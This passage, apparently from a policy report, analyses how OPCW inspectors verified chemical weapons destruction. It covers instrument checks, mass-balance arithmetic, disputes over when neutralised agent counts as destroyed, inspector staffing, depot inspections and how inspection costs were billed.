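The wording "shall be used for inspection purposes" is stronger than a permission. If the operator's temperature gauge is good enough and its readings are authentic, inspectors are supposed to use it instead of asking for a second one. This saves money and avoids both cutting extra openings into pipes that contain mustard or nerve agent and some arguments over consent to install the OPCW's own equipment.

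The drawback is that the inspectors then depend on the organisation they are inspecting. If a gauge on Pueblo's metal heater reads 1,000°F, authentication can show that the figure on the inspectors' screen is the one the gauge sent, but not that the gauge is accurate or that it is measuring the coolest part of the steel rather than the air beside the heating element. Similarly, in the American delegation's example from 1983, a person leaning on a scale produces a reading that is genuine but wrong.

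Inspectors therefore have to check the instrument as well as its readings. Under the model agreement, they can confirm that the state's equipment meets the technical requirements before they use it, and the attachments set out how the state will calibrate it, maintain it and protect it from tampering. If the equipment is integral to the process, the state's staff do the routine maintenance and calibration while inspectors watch. Inspectors may then test whether it does what the state claims. This applies during planned stoppages, when machines are easiest to open. The OPCW may also depend on the plant's technicians to keep its own instruments working.

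Comparing readings also helps protect against falsified records. Neutralising a tonne of mustard takes a roughly predictable amount of caustic and time, and produces a roughly predictable amount of hydrolysate. If the log shows a full day's output but the level in the caustic tank has barely dropped, one of the two readings is wrong. A dishonest operator would have to falsify several records consistently, including some that other departments use. This is much harder than changing one number, though an operator who controlled the whole plant could do it.

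Who controls the monitoring equipment also matters. The OPCW's summary for 2009 mentions equipment dedicated to the inspectors' use, and with readings sent to their own office, inspectors can follow the process without an operator beside them. The arrangement for China gave inspectors less independence. Plant staff kept control of all the cameras, and inspectors watched the live pictures in the plant's control room. The plant also kept recordings of work done while no inspectors were there. When someone else controls a camera, inspectors may miss what happens outside the frame, though resident inspectors can at least walk over to look.

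### When the weights do not add up

With all these readings, inspectors can draw up a mass balance. They compare the agent that should have entered the plant with the agent they can account for. The figures in this example are all invented. A state declares 1,000 shells with 5.0 kg of agent in each, a total of 5,000 kg. The plant drains 4,930 kg and estimates that another 60 kg remains as residue in the shells. The rest is unexplained:

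5,000 − 4,930 − 60 = 10 kg

This is 0.2 percent of the declared amount, or the contents of two shells. Whether it is a concern depends on how accurately the plant can measure.

The size of a typical error is its standard deviation. About two thirds of results normally fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and about 95 percent fall within two. Suppose the filling varied from shell to shell with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. Some shells would have a little too much and others too little, so most of this variation cancels out over the batch. The standard deviation for the total is 0.1 kg multiplied by the square root of 1,000, or about 3 kg. The other errors depend on the equipment:

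| Source of error | Rough instruments | Good instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Filling of the shells | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| Weight of drained agent | 25 kg (0.5%) | 2.5 kg (0.05%) |
| Estimate of residue | 6 kg | 1 kg |
| Combined | 26 kg | 4 kg |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it depends mostly on the largest one. With the rough instruments, a better estimate of the residue would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from weighing the drained agent.

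A gap of 10 kg is no reason for suspicion at the plant with rough instruments, where about seven in ten honest batches would show a gap at least that large in either direction. At the plant with good instruments, only about one honest batch in 60 would. A 10 kg gap there is unusual enough to justify some questions, but a plant that processes hundreds of batches will produce several by chance.

The calculation assumes that the shells contained 5.0 kg on average. States declare the nominal weight of agent in each type of munition, which is the weight it is supposed to hold. If the factory put in 10 grams less per shell decades earlier, that would explain the whole gap. Better scales at the plant would not reveal this. Inspectors could ask the plant to weigh some shells before and after emptying them, but with the variation assumed here, a sample of 100 would leave an uncertainty of about 10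 grams per shell, or about 10 kg for the batch. That is as large as the gap itself, so they would have to weigh most of the shells.

The casing count is much more useful at this point. If 1,000 shells went in and inspectors have seen 1,000 empty bodies come out, the missing 10 kg cannot be two intact shells taken off the line. A thief would have had to take the agent from opened shells or from the tank, so inspectors can concentrate on the pipes, valves and containers between the opening machine and the reactor.

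The inspectors would probably look for ordinary explanations first. They would check the arithmetic and the seals, and ask the state's representative for the operating and calibration records. They might also ask the operator to put a known weight on the scale, look for agent in filters and drains, and analyse another sample of the residue. Under the model agreement, both sides must try to resolve a discrepancy in measurements before the inspection period ends. If necessary, each side records its method and result, and both records go into the preliminary findings. The rule on measurements doesn't specify how large a discrepancy must be before it is treated as an accusation.

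The published rules for China measure destruction in munitions instead of kilograms. Plant staff give the inspectors a daily report of how many weapons they have destroyed, and the inspectors compare it with their own records and observations. They raise any difference immediately and record it in their findings if nobody can explain it. This test is simpler than a mass balance, and more decisive because a count can be exactly right.

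Weights become more informative when inspectors add up many batches. If the same 10 kg went missing from each of 100 batches at the plant with rough instruments, the total gap would be 1,000 kg. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total would be only ten times that of a single batch, or about 260 kg. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times. The gap would then have a real cause, but inspectors would still have to investigate, because the cause could be a scale that always reads low or a nominal weight that is slightly too high.

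It is worth doing because a small percentage of a large stockpile can be a large amount. At Pueblo, 0.2 percent of the mustard would have been 4.7 tonnes, the contents of about 1,560 rounds. Published totals can make such a loss seem easier to measure than it is. The OPCW's total for 2009, 9,696.505 tonnes destroyed at 13 plants, is given to the nearest kilogram, but it is a sum of many recorded quantities, and its last digits reflect careful bookkeeping more than accurate scales.

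### The closing inventory

At the end of an active phase of destruction, paragraph 64 requires inspectors to inventory the weapons that left the depot for destruction and to verify the inventory of those that remain. The records must account for every munition that entered the plant. If 1,000 arrived, for instance, the records might show 950 destroyed, 30 still in the holding area, 12 returned to the depot and eight set aside because the machinery could not handle them.

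The eight rejects need particular attention because they are intact weapons that have left the normal route. Pueblo sent its leaking and other problem munitions to its separate Explosive Destruction System, which by 2019 had destroyed 925 items, including 11 bottles of sample agent. Each transfer moved a weapon from one plant's accounts to the other's, so the two teams' records had to agree. If the main plant recorded sending a weapon that the smaller unit never received, inspectors would know it was missing and could start looking from the date of the recorded transfer.

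The Secretariat then confirms that the state has destroyed the quantity it declared. Within 60 days of the end of each year, the state also reports how much was destroyed at each plant. In 2009, some plants were carrying out treatments that did not count as destruction and so added nothing to the reported amount.

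## Deciding when a weapon counts as destroyed

The Convention does not specify the step at which a weapon counts as destroyed, so even complete plant records can leave the number of destroyed weapons unclear. Paragraph 12 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons and makes the munitions permanently unusable.

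This definition causes little trouble at an incinerator, which destroys the agent within hours. Neutralisation is harder to judge. After the reaction, almost no nerve agent remains, but the plant has a tank of toxic liquid, called the reaction mass, which would be useless in a shell. With sarin, this liquid still contains the carbon-phosphorus bond that the American delegation of 1983 wanted its furnaces to break, so a chemist could in principle use it as a starting material. Whether neutralisation is "essentially" irreversible therefore depends on how much trouble a cheating state might take, and the definition sets no threshold for that. It is also unclear whether the "process" ends with the first step that makes the agent unusable as a weapon or with the last step in the plant.

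Munitions add a second difficulty because a plant may treat the agent and the casing months apart, and in the meantime it has met only half of the definition.

### One plant, two counts

Suppose a state has declared 5,000 tonnes of agent. Its plant neutralises the agent, then burns the resulting reaction mass. So far it has neutralised 1,000 tonnes of agent and burned the reaction mass from 400 of those tonnes. The next year the plant stops neutralising and burns only reaction mass from the other 600 tonnes.

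| | Counting after step one | Counting after step two |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed so far | 1,000 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Share of the stockpile | 20% | 8% |
| Added in the next year | 0 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| Total after that year | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

Under either rule, inspectors at this plant would find 4,000 tonnes untouched, 600 waiting in tanks and 400 finished. If the state had to destroy 20 percent by the end of the first period, it would have met the deadline only if the 600 tonnes in tanks counted as destroyed. Otherwise, it would have destroyed just 8 percent.

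The gap closes once the tanks are empty, so early credit does no lasting harm as long as step two takes place. But a state that already has the credit might leave the tanks full. Late credit gives a state less reason to start neutralising before its furnaces are ready. Live weapons might then stay in a depot for longer, even though step one would remove most of the military danger.

### Waste that leaves the plant

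The United States first faced the question at Aberdeen, Maryland, where its plant neutralised agent but did not treat the resulting liquid. The liquid went to DuPont's Chamber Works, a commercial site at Deepwater, New Jersey, for biological treatment. The United States declared the DuPont site a detached part of the Aberdeen plant, opening the site to OPCW verification. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a leaked cable from the US Embassy in The Hague about meetings in June 2003, gives transparency as the reason.

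Russia objected. Viacheslav Kulebyakin of the Russian Munitions Agency told the Americans that Russia also planned to neutralise its nerve agent and send the liquid to commercial sites. Russian law allowed only six destruction plants, so Russia could not declare those sites as well. He did not want the Aberdeen documents to set a precedent, and he refused to join the consensus on them at that session of the Council. He also wondered why the United States would want the extra burden.

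The Americans answered that the problem should not arise. The agency's former director, Zinovy Pak, had promised in a memorandum dated 14 March that Russia would carry out the final treatment of all its nerve agent at Shchuchye, a plant built with American money. The promise was a condition for releasing $160 million in aid. Kulebyakin replied that Pak had signed without telling him, and that Russia would use a clause allowing the two sides to agree on a different arrangement. He said that hauling the liquid to Shchuchye would cost billions of dollars, partly because Russia would have to lay new track to keep it away from large towns. Another Russian official told the Americans that Pak had lost his job over the memorandum.

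Kulebyakin had a practical case, since treating industrial waste at an existing chemical works is cheaper than building a furnace at every depot. But the American arrangement let inspectors keep monitoring the waste after it left Aberdeen, which they could not have done if it had gone to an undeclared works. The two governments were also arguing, less openly, about when destruction was complete. If the second site was part of the destruction plant, it was hard to maintain that destruction had finished at the first.

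### Russia asks for early credit

By 2007 the argument was about Maradykovsky, in Russia's Kirov region. Russia had to destroy 20 percent of its Category 1 weapons, the most dangerous kind, by 29 April 2007. Ten days earlier, Kelle (2007), in *From Paper to Reality*, told a conference in Rome that, by one estimate, Russia had destroyed around 16 percent by late 2006. The estimate was controversial because it counted weapons as destroyed after the first step of the process, as the Russian authorities preferred. According to Kelle, the existing facility agreements required the whole process to be finished before a weapon counted.

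Much of the Russian total depended on this choice. In late March 2007 Russia reported 7,007.5 tonnes destroyed, or 17.5 percent of its stockpile, according to SpaceWar's *Russia Destroys Chemical Weapons On Schedule*. DefenceTalk's version of the article attributed 2,899.6 of those tonnes to Maradykovsky, where the agent had been through step one but the reaction mass had not yet gone to a furnace. Without those tonnes, Russia had destroyed about 4,108 tonnes, or 10 percent, and less if other plants also had liquid waiting for a furnace. To reach 20 percent under the stricter rule, it would have had to finish nearly 3,900 more tonnes in a month. According to the article, the agent "loses every trace" of having been a poison only after the furnaces.

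According to Kelle, other states seemed ready to accept Russia's way of counting, which would probably let Russia meet its deadline. Russia's willingness to let inspectors verify the second step had helped persuade them. This exchange was sensible because the main objection to early credit is that the waste may go unchecked afterwards, and inspectors who stay until the tanks are empty can check it.

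The Secretariat and Russia finished negotiating the verification plan and facility agreement for Maradykovsky that same April. The Secretariat used the plan, which was still unapproved, for both its inspections and its public figures. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2007) that November, Director-General Rogelio Pfirter announced that Russia had met the April deadline and had since passed 23 percent. He said the Secretariat calculated the Russian percentages according to the plan it had agreed with Russia. In the same passage he reaffirmed "in its entirety" his June statement to the Council on Maradykovsky, which American diplomats had understood to mean that destruction was complete only after the second step.

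Together, these positions suggest that, for the Secretariat, a weapon could enter the totals after step one, but Russia's obligation to destroy it lasted until step two was over. That was probably the most workable answer available, though it meant that "destroyed" in a published percentage no longer meant quite what a reader of paragraph 12 would expect.

### Fourteen months in the Council

The settlement took longer than Kelle had expected. Another leaked cable, the US Embassy in The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2007), describes the Council's September 2007 session, where Russian delegates insisted that destruction was complete after the first step. They suggested several times that the Council put off the Maradykovsky documents without debate. The Americans suspected that the Russians wanted to wait until the incinerator was running. Workers were apparently still testing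 it with harmless liquids.

The United States insisted on a debate and argued that the second step was required. France, Germany, Britain and Chile supported it. France, Germany and Britain also wanted to approve an acceptable version of the documents as soon as possible, and the embassy found little or no concern among the other delegations. Russia would not accept a decision that treated destruction as complete only after the second step, or one that referred to verification under Article IV. That article requires member states to destroy their weapons and gives inspectors the right to verify the destruction. If the second step fell under Article IV, Russia would have a duty to the other member states to carry it out as part of destroying its weapons. Otherwise, Russia could presumably have treated the step as ordinary waste disposal and admitted inspectors only as a courtesy.

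One objection was enough to delay a document, so the United States and Russia could each hold up the other's. The United States deferred the Maradykovsky facility agreement. Russia deferred changes to the documents for two American sites, Newport in Indiana and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. No delegation had commented on the Newport changes, and the embassy described those for one of the Pine Bluff plants as relatively minor. At a reception, the American ambassador asked the Russians not to hold up an unrelated agreement on a commercial chemical plant, and they let it proceed.

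The Council deferred the Newport and Maradykovsky documents again in March 2008, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifty-Second Session of the Executive Council* (2008). It approved them in June, along with the documents for Pine Bluff and for Leonidovka, another Russian plant. The OPCW's *Summary of the Fifty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2008) lists these approvals without giving their terms, but the timing strongly suggests a package deal. The Council approved the Maradykovsky facility agreement on 25 June, fourteen months after the Secretariat and Russia finished negotiating it. When the plant later needed changes, the draft decision in the OPCW's *Amendments to the Facility Agreement with the Russian Federation* (2013) included a clause recognising that the agreement set no precedent for other plants.

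Inspectors were at Maradykovsky throughout the dispute, but their evidence could not have ended it, because the disagreement was about what paragraph 12 required. The embassy's account records no quarrel over how much agent the plant had neutralised or whether the furnace was working. In September 2007 Russia told the other delegations that it had drained all the plant's spray tanks and 85 percent of its aerial bombs, and saying so did not weaken its case. Inspectors had no authority to interpret the treaty for the member states and could only apply whichever end-point their plan contained.

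### Different end-points at different plants

The Council's approvals did not set one rule for all plants. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2009), Pfirter described two Russian plants that were counting destroyed weapons differently that July. Maradykovsky was heating reaction mass and empty munition bodies from weapons it had already reported as destroyed. Workers there had mutilated the bodies by welding the screw thread at the nose, presumably so that nobody could fit a new fuze.

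Leonidovka had a stricter test. It could report weapons as destroyed only when the reaction mass contained less than 0.1 percent agent by weight and the drained bodies, which workers cut up, had been through a furnace. The plant did not have to burn the reaction mass first, so the agent reached its end-point after step one, but the steel reached its end-point later.

Resident inspectors are well placed to apply a test like this, but the 0.1 percent limit on concentration does not by itself limit the quantity of agent left. Inspectors also need to know the volume in the tanks. Suppose that neutralising 1,000 tonnes of agent produces 2,000 tonnes of reaction mass. The liquid could contain almost 2 tonnes of agent and still pass. If the operator used more reagent and produced 4,000 tonnes, almost 4 tonnes could remain. Even that would be only 0.4 percent of the original agent, spread thinly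 through a liquid that nobody could load into a shell.

These differences help to explain why some treatments in 2009 did not count as destruction. The OPCW's summary for that year does not name the plants, but Maradykovsky's furnace work fits the description, because the same weapons had already been counted. Neutralisation at Leonidovka would also fit where the drained bodies had not yet gone through the furnace, because the plant received credit only after that step.

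It is therefore hard to tell from the annual figures how much work was done each year. Russia's verified destruction rose from 2,184 tonnes in 2008 to 6,374 tonnes in 2009. Much of the increase surely came from new work, because Russia had more plants running. Some of it may have come from work done earlier, because Leonidovka began heat-treating drained munition bodies only in April 2009 and could not have counted those weapons before then.

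Small differences in timing could also decide whether Russia met its next target, 45 percent by the end of 2009. It finished the year with 18,320.5 tonnes destroyed, or 45.84 percent, about 335 tonnes more than it needed. Six months later Leonidovka was still burning reaction mass, although it had finished destroying its sarin-filled bombs, as the OPCW (2010) told the Council. If the reaction mass waiting at Russian plants on 31 December came from more than 335 tonnes of agent, Russia met the target only because the OPCW counted agent as destroyed before step two.

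When the United States officially finished its own programme, the plant at Blue Grass had drained many rocket warheads but had not yet disposed of their casings. These remained under OPCW inspection afterwards.

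## Staffing the plants, and why storage sites got visits instead

OPCW inspectors carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants over 236,150 inspector-days (an inspector-day is one inspector on duty for one day). Director-General Fernando Arias (2024), in *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)*, compared the total to one person working without a break for about 647 years. The first resident inspectors arrived in July 1997, and the last rocket was destroyed in July 2023. Over those 26 years, an average of about 25 inspectors were on duty across all the plants each day, which required a much larger staff.

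### Who the inspectors were

In September 2000 the OPCW employed more than 200 inspectors from about 60 countries, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A member state could reject particular inspectors, and the United States kept Cuban and Iranian nationals out of its sites. Because its staff came from so many countries, the OPCW could usually send a different inspector.

The 33 recruits of 2008 included specialists in chemical munitions, chemical production, health and safety, and analytical chemistry, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2008* (2010). They trained for 12 weeks. In 2009 the OPCW put 29 people from 19 countries through a 13-week course. They attended lectures, worked through inspection procedures in table-top exercises, and carried out mock inspections at declared sites. They also handled live chemical warfare agents and practised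 protecting themselves from exposure. They did part of their on-the-job training at a working American destruction plant.

Most OPCW staff must leave after seven years. If the inspectorate stayed at about 200, this limit alone would have forced the OPCW to replace 28 or 29 people a year, close to the number it trained in 2008 and 2009. Turnover may keep inspectors from growing too comfortable with the plants they watch, but it also removes people just as they become most useful, and member states have repeatedly made exceptions. In 2011 the Conference revised the Director-General's exceptional power to keep staff beyond seven years (OPCW, 2011). Since 2014 it has also let the Director-General rehire former inspectors, renewing that permission four times.

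### Five people for a 24-hour plant

The usual team at an American plant had five members and stayed for six weeks, according to Gardner's (2021) report for the escort agency, *DTRA Accomplishes Chemical Weapons Treaty Mission during COVID-19 Pandemic*. Each team's tour is called a rotation.

If five inspectors covered a plant day and night and each worked 12 hours every day, two or three would be on duty at a time. If each worked eight hours every day, there would usually be one or two. The American delegation of 1983 had wanted at least two inspectors on the operating shift at Tooele, so five was about the smallest team that could have met that standard. It was too few to have every speciality on every shift. The team's chemist might be off duty when an important sample came out of the reactor, and another inspector would have to watch the sampling.

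Six-week rotations also meant eight or nine handovers a year at each plant. Each new team had to rely on its predecessor's records for every open question, such as a rejected shell or a gauge awaiting repair. Newcomers could not enter the plant until they had completed its safety training, so the two teams probably had to overlap.

The OPCW's annual figures suggest that some rotations were shorter. Five people on site for six weeks make 210 inspector-days, but the average rotation in 2009 took only 106. Some teams must have been smaller or stayed for less time, and the average may include short visits such as engineering reviews.

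### Staffing by the clock

The table compares two busy years with 2020, when only the United States was still destroying declared weapons. The 2020 figures come from OPCW (2021), and the averages are calculated from the totals.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants inspected | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| Rotations at plants | 147 | 131 | 29 |
| Inspector-days at plants | 14,258 | 13,926 | 3,798 |
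| Inspectors at plants on an average day | 39 | 38 | 10 |
| Inspector-days per plant | 951 | 995 | 1,266 |
| Tonnes of agent destroyed | 4,137 | 9,697 | 592 |
| Inspector-days per tonne | 3.4 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Depots inspected | 17 | 14 | 2 |
| Inspector-days at depots | 745 | 699 | 54 |
| Inspector-days per depot | 44 | 50 | 27 |

The plants destroyed more than twice as much agent in 2009 as in 2008, but inspectors spent slightly less time there. A plant needs a team whenever it is running, and the team is about the same size however fast the plant works. Inspection therefore took the least inspector time per tonne when the plants ran at full speed, and the most near the end, when a few plants were working through the last and most difficult weapons.

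An average of 38 inspectors at 14 plants is fewer than three per plant, well below the usual American team of five. Much of the difference is probably because some plants operated for only part of the year. India's last plant, for example, finished on 16 March 2009, and three others finished that year. Five inspectors staying at one plant for all of 2009 would have used 1,825 inspector-days, nearly twice the average per plant.

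(The OPCW gives two totals for plants and depots in 2009. The entries in its table add up to 14,625 inspector-days, but a later paragraph gives 13,995. Somebody probably swapped two digits, because 13,296 plus 699 makes exactly 13,995.)

Chemical weapons inspections accounted for 83 percent of inspector-days in 2009, and the destruction plants alone accounted for 76 percent. Most of the rest went to inspections of the chemical industry. About 50 inspectors were in the field on an average day. If the OPCW still employed about 200, it needed four inspectors on the payroll for each one in the field. The other three were presumably training, travelling, writing reports or resting after a tour.

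### Why the depots got visits

Some depots held thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in complete shells, which are more useful to an army or a thief than half-dismantled ones. Yet in 2009 inspectors spent about 50 inspector-days at the average depot, a twentieth of the time they spent at the average plant. They made 23 inspections at 14 depots that year, an average of one per depot every seven months or so, and each inspection took about 30 inspector-days on average.

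Storage sites got visits rather than continuous presence because of the storage rules in *A. Declarations*, the OPCW's online text of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex. Soon after a state declares a depot, inspectors check the declared inventory. They may seal the stock during the count so that nobody can move shells from a counted building to an uncounted one. The seals come off after the count unless both sides agree otherwise, so the system does not depend on permanent seals.

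After that, the state may maintain its weapons but may not replace the agent or the munition bodies. The size of the stock may change only through shipments that the state reports to the team at the plant, so inspectors know at any later visit how many shells should be left.

A state gets 48 hours' notice of these unpredictable visits, or less if there is an urgent problem. On arrival, the inspectors receive a list of the storage buildings and the number of each type of weapon in each. They may count everything, or only the buildings or types of weapon they choose, and check the items against the agreed records.

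Surprise matters most when a state has several depots. If it knew that inspectors would visit one in March and another in June, it could hide a shortage at the first by borrowing shells from the second and returning them before June. Forty-eight hours' notice leaves it very little time to move nerve agent munitions across the country safely and unnoticed.

Partial counts can also work, because later visits can still find a shortage that earlier ones missed. Suppose a depot has 100 bunkers, a state secretly empties one, and inspectors count 20 bunkers chosen at random on each visit. They have a 20 percent chance of finding the empty bunker on the first visit, a 67 percent chance of having found it by the fifth, and an 89 percent chance by the tenth. At the 2009 rate, however, ten visits would take about six years. A good reason to prefer a full count is that it finds the shortage at the next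 visit.

A plant gives inspectors no second chance of this kind, because it destroys the shells they would need to recount.

Resident teams at the 14 depots would have required nearly as many additional inspector-days as the teams at the plants, assuming the same average of 995. The OPCW would have learned about a theft within hours instead of months. That would have helped a lot against terrorists stealing a few shells, but guarding the depot was the host's job. The inspectors were there to find out whether the host itself was cheating. A state that wanted to keep part of its stockpile could leave those weapons out of its declaration more easily than it could empty a bunker between two counts, and inspectors living at the declared depot would not have found them either.

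OPCW inspectors stopped visiting a storage site once its weapons were gone. In 2008 they made final visits to the depots at Kambarka in Russia and Newport in Indiana and confirmed that both were empty.

### Trying to manage with fewer people

By 2002 the OPCW had good reason to economise. It expected the number of working plants to rise from six to 12 by 2006, according to GAO, and it was already short of money. It had carried out only 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001 and had frozen hiring. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) reported that the OPCW was working with member states to make its inspection procedures more efficient.

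The OPCW describes inspectors at the plants using closed-circuit television and screens that showed the state of the process. With this equipment, one person can follow several rooms at once, so a shift needs fewer people.

The savings soon reach a limit, though. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks. Longer weeks reduce the number somewhat, but a team of five is already close to the minimum. Instruments can replace the second or third inspector on a shift, but replacing the first would leave no inspector on site for part of the day.

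Effort per plant did not fall between 2008 and 2020 in the published figures, although the comparison is rough because plants worked for different parts of each year. The OPCW had more success reducing effort at ordinary chemical factories. In 2008 it again reduced its teams there and combined more inspections into single trips. Inspections in the largest class of factories, which the OPCW calls "other chemical production facilities", took an average of 12 inspector-days in 2008 and eight in 2020. The OPCW can send one fewer inspector to a factory or stay one day less because there is no continuous monitoring to interrupt.

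The clearest relaxation at destruction sites was for very small jobs. In 2020 the United States destroyed one recovered chemical weapon at Dover Air Force Base in Delaware and 30 fuses at Anniston. Inspectors confirmed the destruction afterwards by reviewing documents and video recordings. The United States had proposed that the team already at Blue Grass do the review there. Sending a resident team to Delaware for one old munition would have made little sense. A video of a single item is also fairly easy to check, whereas a plant that destroys hundreds of weapons a day would produce far more video than anyone could review. But reviewing recordings provides weaker evidence than being present, because the inspectors saw only what the operator had recorded.

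#### Day shifts during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic forced a much larger experiment. Most on-site inspection under the Convention stopped in 2020, but Pueblo and Blue Grass kept working and inspectors stayed at both plants. Gardner describes how the arrangements changed:

| | Usual practice | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at each plant | 5 | 4 |
| Length of a rotation | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
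| Physical presence | Day and night | Day shift only |
| Night shift | Inspectors on site | Inspectors watching remotely |

The teams shrank because the OPCW was short of inspectors, and quarantine and longer tours tied up the ones it had. New arrivals spent 14 days in quarantine at a hotel near the plant, so a tour could keep someone away from home for ten weeks. Longer rotations meant fewer journeys and quarantines. Inspectors flew in through Atlanta, Detroit or Dallas instead of the official entry point at Washington Dulles, partly because flights were scarce. According to the escort agency, none of the visiting inspectors caught the virus.

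Chuck Rice, who led the agency's work on the Convention, said the treaty required verification to continue 24 hours a day, 365 days a year. The treaty's wording is less definite, which probably made it easier to accept video for half of the day. In its report for 2020, the OPCW still credited the year's verification to the "continuous presence of inspectors", together with recording equipment and documents.

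This went further than the American proposal of 1983, which would have let cameras replace inspectors only while the plant was idle. In 2020 cameras replaced them during a working shift. An inspector watching remotely could see whatever the cameras covered, but until morning no inspector could walk over to a door, search a departing truck or pick a shell to tag.

The arrangement worked in that destruction continued and the OPCW verified 592 tonnes. But it was a poor test of whether remote watching catches cheating. By the end of the year the United States had destroyed almost 96 percent of its stockpile and was under pressure to finish, so it had very little reason to hide weapons. Inspectors could also still count casings and compare records during the day shift. A state with a stronger motive to cheat would have had a predictable period every night when no inspector was in the building.

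The resident teams also took over the depot inspections. In 2020 they made four, at the two depots beside their plants. These took 54 inspector-days in total, or fewer than 14 per inspection, which is less than half the 2009 average. The teams did not have to travel and already knew the sites, and by then the depots held far fewer weapons.

### The factories that waited

The OPCW kept inspectors in the control rooms of destruction plants while thousands of chemical factories had yet to be inspected. By the end of 2003, it had inspected 514 of 5,460 declared commercial sites, or about 9 percent, according to GAO. More than half of its nearly 1,600 inspections had taken place at military sites. Some of the factories could have made weapons ingredients, so they might have posed a greater proliferation risk than a stockpile already due to be destroyed.

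The figures for 2009 make the objection look stronger. The average industry inspection took about 15 inspector-days, so the inspector time spent at one average destruction plant would have been enough for 65 more industry inspections. The OPCW carried out only 208 that year. It inspected 3 percent of the "other chemical production facilities", and at that rate the average site would wait more than 30 years between inspections.

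The OPCW also gave priority to the destruction plants when inspectors were scarce during the pandemic. It kept its teams at the plants, while industry inspections fell to 82 in 2020 and inspections of abandoned weapons in China stopped. The OPCW could postpone a factory visit, but withdrawing a team from a destruction plant would have meant either stopping the machinery or letting it run unwatched.

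But over a longer period, the plants do not appear to have taken inspectors away from industry. Industry inspections rose from 150 in 2004 to 208 in 2009, while the OPCW was staffing more destruction plants, and industry inspections did not surge when the last plant closed. The OPCW planned 200 inspections of all kinds for 2023, and the Conference approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation complained about the lower figure and pointed out that 241 had been normal before the pandemic.

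The end of continuous presence has so far only returned industry inspection to its old level. The main limit was how many inspections member states were willing to approve and pay for. Possessor states repaid part of the cost of inspections at their own plants, so closing a plant freed inspectors for factory visits but not all the money that had funded their work.

### The inspectorate after the last rocket

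Governments had been arguing for years about what to do with the inspectors once the weapons were gone. Uzumcu (2024), a former Director-General, recalled that some countries wanted to shrink the Secretariat to a small staff for industry inspections and training courses. *The Future of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2013) outlined three futures for the organisation: it could gradually cut the resources for checking destruction, turn towards helping states prepare for chemical attacks, or spread its effort across several aims. Four years later, *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) reported that the debate had still produced no clear decision.

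The inspectorate continued, but its job changed. In November 2023, the OPCW told member states that it was already restructuring the inspectorate. According to the OPCW's *Inspectorate* page, all inspectors now belong to one pool and are trained for several kinds of mission. One of the inspectorate's two units concentrates on industry, and the other handles the remaining chemical weapons work and emergencies such as an alleged attack. A situation centre in The Hague supports teams in the field around the clock. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) described plans for an Office of Special Missions with a small core staff.

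Inspectors still have some destruction to check. By May 2024 Japan had destroyed 88,155 of the 115,520 declared items it had abandoned in China, according to Arias, and several European countries are still disposing of old munitions. In Syria, the OPCW is still trying to account for weapons the former government never properly declared. Arias said its assessment team had deployed 26 times by May 2024. The OPCW described the team's work there as interviews, site visits and sampling, which require different work habits from spending six weeks in a control room.

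The seven-year limit became more of a problem at the same time. In 2023, the year the last plant finished, 35 inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the end of their terms, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Their younger colleagues had gained less experience than usual because of the pandemic. Member states acknowledged in an OPCW text (2023) that the tenure policy might limit what the Secretariat could do.

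Their narrow remedy allows the Director-General to rehire former inspectors for up to three years, after a break in service, if no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may fill no more than a fifth of the inspector posts. The Conference planned to review this rule in 2026. In March 2025 the Council also amended the general tenure policy to allow rehiring in exceptional cases (OPCW, 2025).

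New recruits can no longer learn at a working American plant. Anyone who served at Blue Grass before July 2023 will normally have to leave the OPCW by mid-2030. Arias has warned that a new possessor state might join the Convention, and that the OPCW must be ready to oversee the destruction of its stockpile. If one joins in the 2030s, the OPCW may have to staff the plants with people who have never worked in one, led by a few former inspectors on three-year contracts.

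## Who pays for the inspectors

Under Article IV, paragraph 16, of the Convention, a possessor state pays to destroy its chemical weapons. It also pays for inspecting their storage and destruction, "unless the Executive Council decides otherwise". Article V applies the same rule to former production facilities. The OPCW pays for most of its other work from annual dues, which all member states pay on a scale based on the United Nations' own. In principle, a country without chemical weapons therefore paid nothing towards the inspectors at Russian and American plants.

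The OPCW paid the inspectors' salaries, fares and allowances out of its general fund, then invoiced the possessor state, which had 90 days to pay. All member states covered any costs left off the invoice through their dues. Governments spent the first 18 months of the Convention arguing about which costs the invoice should include.

### What went on the invoice

The OPCW's *Programme and Budget and Working Capital Fund* (1997) contains the first list of inspection costs that possessor states had to pay, which the Conference adopted in May 1997, less than a month after the Convention entered into force. A possessor state had to pay for the inspectors' travel from The Hague, their daily allowances and their salaries, including for days in transit. It also had to pay for monitoring instruments left at the plant, protective equipment, supplies used up during an inspection, interpreters, meals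 and lodging. It could provide some of these itself instead of paying for them.

The Conference postponed a decision on three other kinds of cost: work at headquarters, such as planning inspections, writing reports and negotiating facility agreements; buying and storing equipment and running the OPCW's laboratory; and recruiting and training inspectors. The OPCW would have needed far less of all this without the destruction plants, but the costs were hard to charge to any one state because, for example, an inspector trained in The Hague might serve in Russia one year and Colorado the next.

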